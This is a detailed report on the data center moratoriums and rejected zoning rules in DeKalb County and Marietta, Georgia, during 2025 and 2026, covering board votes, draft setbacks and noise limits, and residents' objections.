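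Commissioner Mereda Davis Johnson wanted the proposal to go through a committee first, and said the Board should understand what a pause would cost the economy, give applicants a chance to speak and look for a less restrictive option. Commissioner Robert Patrick supported the pause. The Board voted 4 to 3 to approve it for 100 days, until October 16. Terry presented it as a short delay that was "not gonna kill any data center project."

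DeKalb was following its neighbors. Douglas County had adopted a 90-day moratorium in March and Coweta County a 180-day one in May, WSB-TV (2025) reported. Bartow County also had a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*.

The 100 days were too short for the county's procedure, in which a text amendment goes to the five community councils, then the Planning Commission, then the Board. In August, two councils recommended denying the first draft and the other three wanted more time. On September 9, the Planning Commission voted 9 to 0 to defer the draft until November, according to DeKalb County (2025). The freeze would therefore have expired three weeks before the commission took it up again.

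On October 7 Tommy Travis of the South DeKalb Coalition, a residents' group, reminded the Board of the October 16 deadline and asked for an extension, according to Citizen Portal's *Public and local officials urge extension of DeKalb data‑center moratorium*. On October 14 the Board extended the freeze to December 16, as planning staff had recommended. Citizen Portal's *Commission extends data-center moratorium to Dec. 16* (2025) gives no vote count. The staff said they needed time to finish the draft and take it through public review. They wanted rules that would let developers reuse old industrial buildings but keep large campuses out of residential areas.

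### Rules or a ban

During the fall, the public debate shifted from the length of the pause to whether the county should allow data centers at all. Many residents now wanted a ban, while the commissioners and planners were working on rules that would allow some.

At the Board's November 20 meeting, Gina Mangham of the group Renew DeKalb said that data centers would "destroy South and East Dekalb, which are Black communities," and called for a complete ban. Edwina Clanton, president of the NAACP's DeKalb branch, also opposed bringing them into the county. Opponents interrupted the meeting several times, and officials asked police to remove some of them. Travis said the proposed rules "aren't perfect, but they are a start."

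Commissioner LaDena Bolton replied that the paper Mangham had brought to support a ban did not rest on work by "reputable research institutions," and she warned that without the moratorium "people can build what they want." The planners' letters to Shadowbox support her warning as it applies to industrial land. Opponents who urged the Board to reject the rules were relying on a temporary freeze to keep data centers out.

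Terry was the commissioner closest to the opponents, but did not support a permanent ban. "There are constitutional issues there," Terry told residents at a town hall on December 10, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Terry wanted a 500-foot buffer around parks, trails and green space, and a SLUP for every data center, so that each would need public hearings and a Board vote. Jim Smith, a member of a community council in north-central DeKalb's District 2, also asked for a SLUP for every data center. The planners' November draft, by contrast, allowed small and medium data centers by right in industrial districts.

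Few members of the public spoke in favor of data centers. One was Michelle Battle, a lawyer and DeKalb resident, who told the Board in October that they could bring significant revenue and infrastructure. Battle also wanted strong local rules and public hearings, according to Citizen Portal's *DeKalb commissioners extend moratorium on new data centers to Dec. 16* (2025). Lorraine Cochran-Johnson, the county's elected chief executive, hosted a town hall with Bolton and Davis Johnson where industry experts explained data centers' effects on energy use and the economy. DeKalb County's *Data Center Town Hall* describes the event as informational and the crowd as standing-room-only.

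The Planning Commission had recommended the revised rules on November 6, with five votes in favor and one abstention. Two weeks later the Board voted 5 to 1 to postpone its decision to December 16, the day the freeze was due to expire. Terry, who cast the vote against, had asked the Board to take public comments on the rules at the December meeting, but no other commissioner supported the request.

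### The December extension and the impact study

Terry told WABE that by mid-December the county had received more than a thousand emails, texts and calls from concerned residents (*DeKalb County pauses expansion as Georgia prepares for more new data centers*). At the December 16 meeting, more than a dozen people raised concerns about data centers. Some told commissioners to stop writing rules and instead reject the Ellenwood campus and all later projects.

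Terry moved to extend the freeze by twelve months to allow time for an independent study of how data centers affect health and the environment. Terry hoped the next county budget would provide up to $250,000 for the study and wanted the work "insulated from developer influence," Rough Draft Atlanta reported. The motion failed 3 to 4. Bolton, Davis Johnson, Patrick and Chakira Johnson voted against, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months* (2025), which leaves Terry, Massiah and Michelle Long Spears in favor.

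Bolton then proposed an extension of about six months, to June 23, 2026, and called it a "great compromise." The Board passed it unanimously, although three commissioners had voted against any freeze in July. The pause had become much less controversial, but the commissioners still disagreed about how long it should last and whether the county should pay for research. Bolton opposed "campus-sized data centers in residential communities" but wanted rules that would bring the county "the greatest benefit with the lowest risk." Massiah, who had heard from constituents about emissions and water, supported more time for research.

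The six-month extension included no money for a study, and Terry said he would keep pushing for one. Dr. Jewel Crawford, a public health physician, told the Board that it was "unconscionable" to consider allowing huge data centers before studying their effects in depth. In November, a county planner told the Planning Commission that the county could not justify minimum distances between data centers and homes without a study, according to PRISM DeKalb's *DeKalb County Planning Commission recommends new data-center regulations* (2025). Planners had removed those distances from the draft by then, but a 500-foot minimum was back in by mid-December.

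That sequence is the best argument for the study. A county that requires 500 feet may have to defend that distance in court, and without research, residents who think it is too short have no better figure to offer. The argument against waiting is that a study takes months, during which only a temporary order keeps developers from building under the old code. The Board could have adopted provisional distances and revised them once it had results, but some projects would have gone ahead before the revision.

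In January 2026 commissioners considered two more proposals. One would have required a countywide health and environmental study before the county issued any land disturbance permit for a data center. The other would have given the county's public health department $15,000 to study local effects, a small fraction of the sum Terry had mentioned in December. The Board put off both until March 10. In June, Shadowbox's lawyer, Simon Bloom, wrote that the county had still not approved money for the research and that no work had begun. Bloom made this claim in a legal dispute with the county, as part of his argument that it kept extending the freeze without a reason.

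### What the December resolution covered

The resolution that DeKalb County posted for the December 16 meeting is a draft that planning staff prepared beforehand, and its end date is not the one the Board adopted. The draft would have extended the freeze to March 26, 2026, 100 days after the meeting. The first freeze had also lasted 100 days. The Board instead adopted Bolton's longer extension. A later draft, dated May 18, 2026, lists June 23 as the end date of the existing freeze. The two drafts otherwise have almost the same wording, so the Board probably changed little in December besides the date.

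The drafts freeze every local approval for a new or expanded data center, from rezonings to certificates of occupancy, but let existing ones stay open. They include no exception for an owner who had spent money on a project after planners said the code allowed it, and no way to apply for one. Shadowbox, which was in that position, had arranged to meet planners on July 17, 2025, to discuss changing its permit from a film studio to a data center. The Board adopted the freeze nine days before the meeting.

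The resolution's broad definition of a data center seems to come from IBM. The planning department had quoted IBM's definition in its February 2025 letter to Shadowbox, and the resolution repeats most of that definition. IBM was describing a technology, so it had no need to distinguish a closet of servers from a campus.

Read literally, the ban on granting or denying permits prevented the Board from either approving or rejecting the Ellenwood campus. In December, residents asked commissioners for both a longer freeze and a vote against the campus, but the text did not allow both at once. The ban also suited commissioners who, like Massiah, wanted rules before they decided any case.

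The preamble names only two specific concerns, residents' access to power and to water, and otherwise refers in general terms to health, safety, welfare and quality of life. It does not mention noise, diesel exhaust or the history of landfills in south DeKalb, which Terry and residents had raised. The county has much more control over water than over power, because it runs its own water system, while the utilities and the state decide how to supply power.

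The resolution's stated purpose is to give the county time "to establish terms and definitions" and consider new regulations, and it orders the planning and law departments to study the effects of data centers. The county listed the fiscal impact as "None," so existing staff were to do the work. Those staff had consulted Georgia Power and data center developers while drafting the rules, according to DeKalb County (2026). They would not have provided the independent study that Terry wanted.

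Adopting the rules would have removed the reason for the freeze. Terry said after the December vote that if the Board approved the rules in January, "there really wouldn't be a rationale" for another five months. The freeze lasted because the Board kept postponing the rules.

### Waiting for the legislature

The Board had moved its vote on the rules from December 16 to January 27, 2026, to hold a public hearing. Planning staff recommended approving the rules, and the Planning Commission had already supported them. PRISM DeKalb's *DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12* (2026) reported that commissioners still voted unanimously on January 27 to wait until May 12. Patrick had urged them to let the General Assembly finish its session first, because state lawmakers were expected to consider their own data center rules.

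The delay made some sense, because a state law could have overridden parts of a local code or given counties information they lacked. Waiting until May also let in no new projects, since the freeze already ran to June 23. But it left only six weeks between the planned vote and the end of the freeze. If the Board wanted more changes in May, it would have to extend the freeze a third time or accept applications under the 2015 code.

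None of the major data center bills passed, so the county learned little from the wait. The Board did not adopt its rules in May, and by May 18 the county had drafted a resolution to extend the freeze from June 23 to August 12, again to allow time to consider regulations.

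## DeKalb County's June 2026 extension and its rejected rules

The resolution that county staff drafted in May would have ended the freeze on August 12, but by early June some commissioners wanted it to last much longer. At a committee meeting in Stonecrest, Robert Patrick suggested another year so that the Board could see what direction the Public Service Commission (PSC) took after its November elections. Ted Terry said the next day that he would also support a year, to study the effects on health, the environment and the power grid, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Some DeKalb leaders want to double distance required between data centers, homes* (2026). Terry's reason was more relevant to the county's rules, because the PSC has no authority over where data centers can be built.

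### The June 9 vote

Rachel Bragg, the county's deputy planning director, asked the Board on June 9 to extend the freeze. 95.5 WSB's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium through September* (2026) reports that staff recommended 100 days from June 23. That was twice the extension in the May draft. Several speakers at the public hearing wanted a longer extension, and one said "forever would be great."

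Terry moved for a one-year extension, and Michelle Long Spears suggested nine months. The county attorney advised commissioners to base the length on how much time the planning staff needed to research and refine the rules, WABE reported. The nine-month motion failed, and the Board then passed the 100-day extension 5 to 2. The attorney's advice made legal sense because a county can more easily defend a period its planners asked for than one it chose because residents wanted data centers kept out.

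News reports of the vote do not name the two dissenters or give their reasons. The dissenters may have wanted a longer freeze, as Terry and Long Spears did, or no freeze.

Nicole Massiah, who chairs the Board's planning committee and represents the area around the Ellenwood site, explained her support in a press release. Her position was "no data centers in District 3 backyards," but she said she did not oppose technology or economic development. Residents had asked about water, power, noise and the effect on nearby neighborhoods, and Massiah said they deserved answers before the county made decisions that could last for decades. She also rejected the charge that she had not listened to them. She did not specify in the release whether "backyards" included the industrial land in her district, where the proposed rules would have allowed data centers.

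According to the release as printed in Atlanta Daily World's *Commissioner Massiah applauds extension of data center moratorium* (2026), the freeze ends on September 30. WSB-TV (2026) quoted the same release but gave the date as September 26. A DeKalb County notice confirms that the previous extension ran through June 23. If June 23 counts as the first of the 100 days, the last is September 30, so September 26 is almost certainly an error.

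The Board's vote gave it more time to study data centers, but that afternoon Massiah's committee ran out of time for three data center proposals from Terry's district office, according to the minutes in DeKalb County's *PECS-Planning, Economic Development & Community Services Committee* (2026). One was a request for planners to update the draft rules. The Board had already delayed the other two, which would require a study and pay for it, in January, and the committee put them off again. By June, the $15,000 for the study was to go to Science for Georgia, a nonprofit that would also have reviewed the draft rules independently.

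### What the rules would have allowed

The proposed text amendment sorted data centers mainly by size. Planners published a complete ordinance on January 22, 2026, in DeKalb County's *Application of the Director of Planning and Sustainability to amend Chapter 27* (2026), and revised it in a fourth draft dated June 18. The table compares the January text with the county's summary of the June version. The county has two office districts and two industrial districts (light and heavy).

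| Class | Floor area | Office districts | Industrial districts, January | Industrial districts, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 sq ft | Allowed as part of another use | Not listed | Not listed |
| Minor | Under 20,000 sq ft, no substation | SLUP | By right | By right |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 sq ft | SLUP | By right | SLUP |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999 sq ft, with a substation | Not allowed | SLUP | SLUP |
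| Campus | 500,000 sq ft or more | Not allowed | SLUP | SLUP, with a cap of 1 million sq ft |

The rejected rules would also have required major data centers and campuses to be on land that the county's long-range plan marked for industry. Rezoning a residential lot would not have been enough unless the county also changed the plan. These conditions would have ruled out residential land like the Ellenwood site. They would also have ended the planners' practice of treating a large data center on industrial land as a utility or a warehouse, which had let companies build without a Board vote.

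The planners counted every floor of a building toward its size, along with outdoor equipment such as substations. This would have prevented confusion like that over the size of the Ellenwood campus.

The July 2025 draft, posted by DeKalb County (2025), included electrical load in its definitions of data center classes. It described minor data centers as having a load of 1 to 5 megawatt-hours, a unit of energy, but the planners must have meant megawatts. By January they had dropped load from the definitions. Yet the planners estimated that an 80,000-square-foot data center could draw 12 MW, two-thirds as much as the disputed project in Marietta. The January draft would have allowed a building of that size by right in an industrial district.

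The June definitions also left gaps. Medium data centers could not have a substation and major ones needed one, so a 50,000-square-foot building with its own substation fit no class. The January draft had avoided this problem by letting medium data centers include a substation.

January's largest exception was for old industrial sites. A company could build a data center of any size there without a SLUP if it met these conditions:

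- industrial, warehouse or manufacturing buildings stood on the site before December 31, 2024;
- no business had held an active license there for six months;
- the project enlarged the building footprint or paved area by no more than 25%;
- the site was at least 500 feet from residential land, or a major road lay between them.

The exception served the planners' aim of steering developers toward disused buildings. It also let developers build a campus without a hearing, which Terry and many residents opposed. The June draft removed the exception and required a SLUP for any reuse or reconstruction of an industrial site, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

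### Distances, cooling and noise

The January draft would have required a data center in an industrial district to be at least 500 feet from any residential or mixed-use lot and from any county park or trail. The distance from homes fell to 300 feet where a highway or major arterial road ran along the property line. Planners would have measured from the nearest building, driveway, parking lot or other improvement, which would have protected neighbors more than measuring from the main building alone. But the Board could reduce these buffers for the largest projects when it granted them a SLUP. Small projects, which needed no Board vote, could not get this reduction.

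Major data centers and campuses also had to keep 100 feet clear along any boundary with non-industrial land, plant trees and build a wall at least eight feet high. They could not be within half a mile of a high-capacity transit stop. Buildings could be up to 75 feet tall, or 150 feet if renewable sources offset at least 45% of the energy used.

The January draft required closed-loop cooling and banned evaporative systems. The June version also allowed "other cooling equipment shown to decrease water usage" if the county's watershed department approved it, according to DeKalb County. The change would have let the county accept new technology, but it would also have replaced a clear ban with case-by-case decisions.

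Noise at any property line could not exceed 65 decibels by day or 55 at night. The June draft added that the county would measure sound with both A-weighting and C-weighting. A-weighting follows the sensitivity of the human ear and discounts low frequencies, while C-weighting counts more of the low hum from large fans and generators. The second measurement addressed a common complaint, because a data center can meet an A-weighted limit and still produce a hum that neighbors hear indoors.

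The draft required backup generators to meet the federal Tier 4 standard, the strictest for diesel engines. Operators could test them for up to ten hours a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and could not run them for more than 72 hours in a row, with no exception for longer blackouts.

Each application would have had to include studies or plans on noise, water, energy, lighting, transmission lines, trees, stormwater and sewage. The water plan had to show that the project would not "significantly strain" the county's supply. The energy plan had to show that renewable sources would offset at least 10% of the power used, while Terry had wanted 100% clean energy. Operators would then have had to report on their compliance every year.

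The draft set numerical limits on noise, height and distance but none on how much water or electricity a data center could use. For water and electricity, the county would have relied on the developer's studies and, for larger projects, on the Board's judgment of those studies. Staff defended this as a start, writing that the rules "may not address every potential issue" and that the county could refine them with experience.

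DeKalb had little experience with data centers. Its planners counted only two in the county, one of 3,350 square feet and the other of 88,000. The rules had to cover campuses more than ten times the size of the larger one.

### How the drafts changed

Most of the revisions made the rules stricter. The November 2025 draft already required 500 feet between a data center and residential land. That month, senior planner Tricia Prevost told the Planning Commission that the county could not justify a rule on spacing between data centers without a study, PRISM DeKalb (2025) reported. By December 2, the planners had also applied the 500-foot requirement to parks and trails, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center TA Draft 3* (2025). In January, they extended the residential distance requirement to mixed-use lots.

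The June changes came from the meeting in Stonecrest, where Long Spears and LaDena Bolton asked for a 1,000-foot buffer. Jackie Malcom, who lives in south DeKalb, wanted at least a mile. Bolton also wanted to ban campuses of 500,000 square feet or more. Chakira Johnson, the Board's presiding officer, told staff to bring back a revised draft on June 23.

Staff capped campuses at 1 million square feet instead of banning them. Few recent proposals in Georgia would have met that limit. The county's summary applies the cap to "improved area" in one place and to "total disturbed area," the land a builder clears or grades, in another. The second reading is much stricter, because 1 million square feet of land is only about 23 acres. The Ellenwood developer had offered to leave about 40 of its 95 acres undisturbed, so that project could have disturbed about 55 acres, more than twice the limit.

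Sources disagree on the size of the new buffer. WABE reported that the June 18 draft raised the buffer around residential property from 500 to 750 feet, as did Williams (2026) in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*. The county's summary lists 500 feet for residential land and 750 feet for parks and trails, and marks only the 750 feet as new. The summary covers the June revision, because it includes the campus cap that both reporters described. Either the planners raised both distances and left one change out of the summary, or the reporters mistakenly applied the new figure to homes. The distance for homes is therefore uncertain, though the 750 feet for parks is fairly certain.

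The reports also differ on the threshold for a SLUP, which WABE put at 100,000 square feet and Williams at 20,000. The county's summary supports Williams, since it lists a SLUP as required for medium data centers in every district that allowed them.

### The June 23 denial

Johnson had expected the Board to put off the rules again on June 23 to give everyone time to read the new draft, which the county had published less than a week earlier. At least a dozen residents spoke against the draft that morning, and nobody spoke for it. "You want our comments on something that we haven't seen," said Gina Mangham, who had called for a complete ban the previous November.

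Commissioners Massiah, Bolton and Johnson argued that the county code had to define and regulate data centers. "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them," Bolton said. Patrick asked about water. Reginald Wells, who runs the county watershed department, replied that DeKalb would never let a new development deplete its resources and that developers would pay for any upgrades they needed. Terry wanted more research on whether large data centers heat the neighborhoods around them.

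Terry moved to postpone the rules for nine months, and Bolton seconded the motion. Johnson pointed out that the Board hadn't set its 2027 meeting dates, so Terry changed his motion to postpone the rules until December 15. Mereda Davis Johnson proposed a two-week delay, then a delay until August 11. The Board voted 5 to 2 for August 11.

Late that afternoon, Davis Johnson and Patrick moved to reopen the matter and deny the amendment. All the commissioners who voted supported the denial, including those who had argued for rules that morning. Davis Johnson said that she and the public wanted the amendment denied. Patrick gave no explanation at the meeting, and Williams could not reach him afterward. Neither WABE nor Williams reported a reason from any other commissioner.

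The lack of stated reasons matters most for Bolton's vote. In December she had warned residents that if the county refused all data centers without legal grounds, developers could sue and "get what they want," according to WABE's *DeKalb County considering regulations on data centers* (2025). Her vote fits that view if she thought this draft was too weak and expected another soon. She may also have been responding to the crowd.

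The denial closed the item, which a postponement would have left open. On June 29, Massiah's committee took up a proposal it had not reached on June 9, which would have planners update the draft. A county lawyer said the proposal was moot because it would change an item that was no longer active. Massiah was ready to drop it, but Patrick asked to send it to the Board without a recommendation and discuss it there, according to draft minutes from DeKalb County (2026). The committee sent it to the July 7 meeting.

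### A freeze with no rules pending

In July, DeKalb was refusing applications so that it could write rules, but the Board had no draft before it. The Board had approved the 100-day extension because staff said they needed the time to finish the text amendment. Two weeks later, it rejected the amendment and left the freeze in place.

This weakened the county's position in any lawsuit. In the Roswell case, the Georgia Supreme Court accepted a short halt while the city prepared a new ordinance, which it later adopted. DeKalb could argue that rejecting a poor draft is part of writing a good one, and that its planners had a year of research to build on. That argument would be credible only if they began a new draft soon.

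The county made no such promise in its first public statement on the denial, on July 2. The planning department thanked residents and experts and acknowledged that its project was "unable to capture all the concerns of the community." It hoped the work would serve as "a foundation for future efforts to regulate data centers," according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*. The department did not announce a new draft or a date for one, and it closed the web page where residents had sent comments.

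Dukes reported on television the same day that the county had extended the freeze to September to study the effects on infrastructure and draft new regulations. Officials urged people to attend meetings and raise concerns about utility costs, water and noise. The advice was useful because several companies had proposed data centers in southwest DeKalb, but residents had no new draft regulations to respond to.

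The denial carried a risk for opponents. The June draft they helped defeat would have required large projects on light-industrial land to win a vote of the Board. In December, Terry had told residents that if the freeze ended without new rules, the old code would apply again and data centers could go through staff review. "Those applications would not have any public hearing," he said. In 2024 the county had already written non-binding letters stating that two light-industrial sites, on Bouldercrest Road and International Park Drive, could have data centers.

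Their choice still made sense if they expected the Board to keep renewing the freeze. Under the new rules, developers could have applied for SLUPs, but during the freeze nobody could apply for anything. But the county had little time to write a replacement. In 2025, planners had scheduled their first draft to go before the community councils in August, the Planning Commission on September 9 and the Board on September 30. On the same timetable, a new draft would have reached the Board on the day the freeze ran out, if no one asked for a delay.

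## Marietta's pause of July 2026

Marietta's council adopted a data center pause on July 8, 2026, after a month of protest over two sites beside Interstate 75. The council had already rezoned land on Bells Ferry Road for a large data center campus, and it was due to decide that night on a much smaller project on Powers Ferry Place. Marietta had not written any data center rules at that point, unlike DeKalb, which spent a year drafting rules and then rejected them.

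### The campus on Bells Ferry Road

The council approved the Bells Ferry campus in June 2025, but sources disagree on the day. A residents' petition, *Stop the data center in Marietta GA*, gives June 11, while *Not in My Backyard* (2026) gives June 17. June 11 is more likely because it was the second Wednesday of the month, when the council usually meets. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Proposed data center on Powers Ferry Place in Marietta faces backlash* (2026) incorrectly places the approval less than a month before the July 2026 vote.

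The developer was Grind Capital Group, an Atlanta real estate investment firm that applied under the name MMM Acquisitions. The site covers about 31 acres and held little besides a cell tower and five billboards. The firm planned two buildings of 213,600 and 133,600 square feet and a four-acre substation, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council approves plan for 31-acre data center*. The city council unanimously changed the zoning from retail to light industrial. It also approved a special permit to move the cell tower, according to Hoodline's *Marietta Neighbors Go to War Over 108MW Data Center Next Door* (2026).

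At 108 MW, the campus would have drawn six times as much power as the Powers Ferry project. Data Center Map's *GrindCap Marietta Campus* lists 48 MW of computing equipment for one building and 24 MW for the other, so the remaining 36 MW was presumably for cooling and other support.

City staff expected the campus to bring "considerable tax revenue" to Marietta and its school system. But homes stood close by, and staff urged the council not to relax its rules on setbacks, landscape buffers, building height or trees. They also warned that the plan needed more exceptions than it appeared to. The developer's lawyer, Kevin Moore, said the campus would provide more than $70 million in tax revenue, according to East Cobb News' *Citizens to protest forthcoming Bells Ferry Road data center* (2026). The article does not give the number of years this figure covers. The campus would employ about 40 people.

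By June 2026 the project had stalled. East Cobb News' *Citizens urge Marietta City Council to scuttle data center* reported that, according to the city, a proposal for up to 100 MW had fallen through and later talks about 60 MW or less had been unsuccessful. The developer had no agreement to buy electricity from Marietta Power, the city's electric utility. Baxtel's *Grindcap*, an entry in a directory of data centers, shows no permits for the larger building. But the new zoning remained in place, so the developer could revive the campus without asking the council for another rezoning.

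### The storage building on Powers Ferry Place

Prime Storage applied on May 19, 2026, to put a data center in part of its self-storage building at 1155 Powers Ferry Place. Its parent, Prime Group Holdings, is a real estate company based in New York State. The 10.7-acre property lies between the interstate and an apartment complex, with a hotel to the south. Another data center operates nearby, at 1130 Powers Ferry Place. State Representative Gabriel Sanchez, who opposed the new project, said the existing center dated from 2018.

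The land was zoned for community retail, and Prime asked to keep that zoning with a data center as an additional use. Prime said it would convert about 40% of the building. Its application, included in the City of Marietta's *Rezoning Application Analysis* (2026), lists 21,570 square feet of server rooms, 15,365 of support space and 6,317 of offices. The total is 43,252 square feet, nearly half of the 90,000 that news reports give for the building. Prime argued that only the server rooms, which it counted as 22% of the building, were a new kind of use.

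Prime also wrote that "limited" equipment might go outdoors on existing pavement. City staff concluded from the plans that the company would demolish most of the outdoor storage units to make room for this equipment. That mattered to neighbors because the outdoor equipment would probably make most of the noise.

The application gave the project's size as 18 MW, but Prime's lawyer, Parks Huff, told the city's planning commission it was 12 MW, according to 95.5 WSB's *Residents push back as proposed Marietta data center moves forward* (2026). Huff may have meant the servers alone. His figure is two-thirds of the application's, and at Bells Ferry two-thirds of the planned capacity (72 of 108 MW) was for computing.

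Either figure is high for the floor area. Prime planned to use 18 MW in about half the space that DeKalb's planners had estimated would need 12 MW. Rules based only on floor area, like DeKalb's rejected draft, would therefore have understated the project's power demand.

Huff's main argument for the location was that it would reduce latency, the delay between a request for data and the response. Prime said that nearby servers would help hospitals, traffic control and emergency services. But the benefit is small. Light travels about 125 miles through optical fiber in a millisecond, so moving servers about 20 miles from downtown Atlanta to Marietta would save users in Marietta roughly a third of a millisecond on each round trip. Few hospital or traffic systems would work noticeably better as a result.

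The location made more sense given Prime Group's business plan. In April the company had announced that it would develop data centers across its properties, which are in markets with about 95% of the US population. If the Marietta project succeeded, Prime could repeat it at its storage facilities in other cities.

### From the June meeting to the July hearing

The protests began over Bells Ferry. In early June a group called Not For Us—Cobb County announced on its website that the council would hold a public hearing on data centers on June 10. City officials called this misinformation and said the agenda had no such item. Dozens of residents came anyway and used the general comment period to ask the council to reverse its 2025 vote.

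Perry Barrett, who lives near the Bells Ferry site, brought a petition and asked for a moratorium until the city had studied the environmental effects. JoAnne Cheek, a 30-year resident of the area, said the city had not advertised the rezoning enough. The city replied that it had given public notice, taken comments and held a two-and-a-half-hour town hall, according to WSB-TV's *Marietta City Council faces opposition over data center plans* (2026). Another resident, Tracy Stevenson, objected to the protest because "there is no deal" to build anything. Stevenson was right that talks had stalled, but opponents also had reason to worry because the zoning would remain after the talks ended.

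Council members did not respond to the speakers that night, but they had political reasons to pay attention. The next city election was due in 2027, and one of the speakers, Sam Foster, had nearly unseated Mayor Steve Tumlin in 2025. The county's Democratic committee supported the protest, and many of the activists belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA).

Prime had filed its application three weeks earlier, but the opponents were still focused on Bells Ferry. Aujé Herndon, a DSA organizer, said he learned of the Powers Ferry project only about a week before the planning commission considered it on July 1. At that hearing, Susan Clark asked for a moratorium on "this and other data centers in Marietta." Don Barth, who lives nearby, said "this could be a good use" but that the public did not have enough information, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta Planning Commission forwards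 data center proposal*. The commission voted 4 to 3 to recommend approval.

Marietta Blue Ladies United, a progressive group, then urged residents to call council members. One of its organizers, Jean Allred, wanted a moratorium until the city had rules on energy use and pollution, and described the city staff's analysis as "overwhelmingly not supportive" of the project. Laura Murdoch, a homeowner in the area, went further, writing to the council after the July 8 meeting that staff had recommended denial.

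Staff had made no recommendation, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta to hear data center proposal off Delk Road*, but their findings favored the opponents. Marietta's long-range plan set the area aside for offices and shops serving the region, and staff concluded that the request conflicted with the plan because a data center operated more like an industrial facility. They added that the storage business was already a viable use of the land, so Prime could not easily argue that the property needed rezoning to have value.

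### The votes on July 8

Opponents filled the council chamber and the lobby on July 8, and others, turned away for lack of space, watched through the windows. Early in the meeting, the council voted unanimously to stop considering new data center applications through December 31. Just over two hours later, after the hearing on Powers Ferry, it voted 7 to 0 to table Prime's request until August 12.

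Joseph Goldstein, whose ward includes the site, asked for the delay, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta delays data center request; issues moratorium*. Cheryl Richardson also favored waiting because she had "too many sound questions" and wanted to see a noise study and speak with Prime's sound engineer. When Huff pointed out that the neighboring data center had operated without incident, Richardson replied that "just because we've done it once doesn't mean we should do it twice."

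The audience applauded Richardson, who told them not to assume she was against the project. Taylor Arnold, an activist who opposed it, thought the council was "pandering" and would approve it in August anyway. The council did approve the project that month, with conditions, East Cobb News reported in *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*.

### The arguments over Powers Ferry

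Chuck Clay, a former state senator who represented Prime, told the council that the Marietta Board of Lights and Water (BLW), which runs the city's electric and water utility, had power to sell and that Prime was ready to buy it. He said the council could "flip the switch, and generate millions of dollars for this city." Huff said Prime would pay market rates for electricity. Prime had also promised in its application to pay for any new infrastructure the project needed, and it expected no increase in other customers' bills.

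To limit noise, Prime offered enclosed generators, a sound barrier, a buffer zone and a ten-foot fence designed to absorb sound. It agreed to keep the data center to 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, Atlanta Community Press Collective reported. Marietta's noise ordinance already limited the sound reaching homes to 65 decibels by day and 60 after 11 p.m. Prime's nighttime limit was ten decibels lower, which most people hear as about half as loud.

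Those city limits are A-weighted. Marietta also has C-weighted limits for low-frequency hum of 84 decibels by day and 79 at night. Prime's offer, as reported, included no C-weighted limit and did not specify where the city would measure the sound. A limit of 50 decibels at the property line protects neighbors more than the same limit at an apartment window farther away.

Cooling was closely tied to the noise question. Prime proposed a closed-loop system and expected no increase in water use. City staff accepted that such systems save water but noted that air-cooled ones need high-velocity fans that run day and night. They wrote that Prime had supplied no equipment specifications. The city's data sheet for the project also lists both water use and sewage as "not provided". The council therefore had no technical evidence that Prime could keep its promise, so Richardson's request for a noise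 study had a technical purpose as well as reassuring the audience.

Chris Conley, a former professional football player who lives less than four miles from the site, raised concerns about air and water pollution, noise and higher electricity rates. One of his daughters has respiratory problems. Murdoch feared a constant low drone that would disturb homes and wildlife, and argued that the building would provide almost no local jobs. Other residents worried about nearby Rottenwood Creek. Huff said he had heard "a lot of fear" from the opponents.

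Some of that fear did come from projects much larger than this one. A closed-loop data center in an existing building is unlikely to strain a city's water supply the way a large campus with evaporative cooling might. But Huff's reply did not address the objection from John Mendoza, who read aloud from the staff analysis that the city had no rules for data centers and asked, "So why are we even considering this?"

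Mendoza lives in Sun Valley Estates, a subdivision in unincorporated Cobb County. People there might hear the data center but could not vote in Marietta's elections, and their county commissioners had no say over land inside the city. Unlike city residents, some of the neighbors who bore the noise would not share in any revenue from the power sales.

### What the pause covered

The council wanted time for more studies and possible changes to its zoning rules, 95.5 WSB reported. "We just want to make sure we're doing the right thing," Mayor Tumlin said, according to East Cobb News. In their reported explanations, officials did not name a particular harm to study or set a date for draft rules. In November the council extended the pause through 2027, WSB-TV reported in *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026).

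Reporters described the pause as a stop on new data center applications. Their accounts do not give a definition of a data center, a minimum size or a list of the permits affected. DeKalb's draft resolutions defined data centers broadly and covered every approval from rezoning to a certificate of occupancy.

Marietta's zoning code did not define "data center," so it mattered whether the moratorium did. Prime called its project "mission critical digital infrastructure" in its application, and Clay told the council that it "isn't even a data center" but a "transmission of information center." If the moratorium also lacked a definition, another company could make the same argument to claim that the pause did not apply to its project. City staff would then have to decide what counted as a data center, as DeKalb's planners had done before their county's freeze.

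The pause exempted both projects that had brought people to City Hall. Reporters did not quote any council member explaining either exemption. The council may have exempted Prime because the company had filed its request seven weeks before the vote and could argue that the earlier rules applied. Prime also argued, in a constitutional challenge attached to the request, that the existing zoning took its property without compensation. Georgia landowners routinely file such challenges to preserve their right to sue. By deciding Prime's case separately, the council avoided an argument over whether it had changed the rules to stop one applicant.

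The council could still have refused Prime's request because it conflicted with the long-range plan. A rezoning applicant has a right to a fair decision but no guarantee of approval. The council could also have paused applications already on file, as DeKalb's draft had, by stopping officials from granting or denying them.

The Bells Ferry campus had been rezoned but still needed building permits. A pause on new rezonings alone would not have affected it, even without an exemption, but a freeze like DeKalb's could have delayed it. The developer might then have sued, claiming a vested right to build under the 2025 zoning. That claim would have been weaker than one from a company that already had permits and had started construction, but the council had little to gain by risking a lawsuit while the project was stalled.

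Because of these exemptions, the moratorium only partly answered residents' objections. Clark had asked for a pause on Prime's project as well as future ones, and the June protesters wanted the council to undo the Bells Ferry approval. The council did not pause Prime's project or reverse the approval. The vote allowed time for new rules, which Allred and others had also requested, but did not guarantee that those rules would apply to the two sites residents cared about.

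The pause could still have some effect, since it stopped other companies from rushing to apply while the city considered changes, and Prime's national plans made further applications plausible. But news coverage of the meeting mentions no third project waiting to file. The council gave up very little by adopting the moratorium in July, which may help explain why its vote was unanimous when the planning commission had split almost evenly on Powers Ferry a week earlier.

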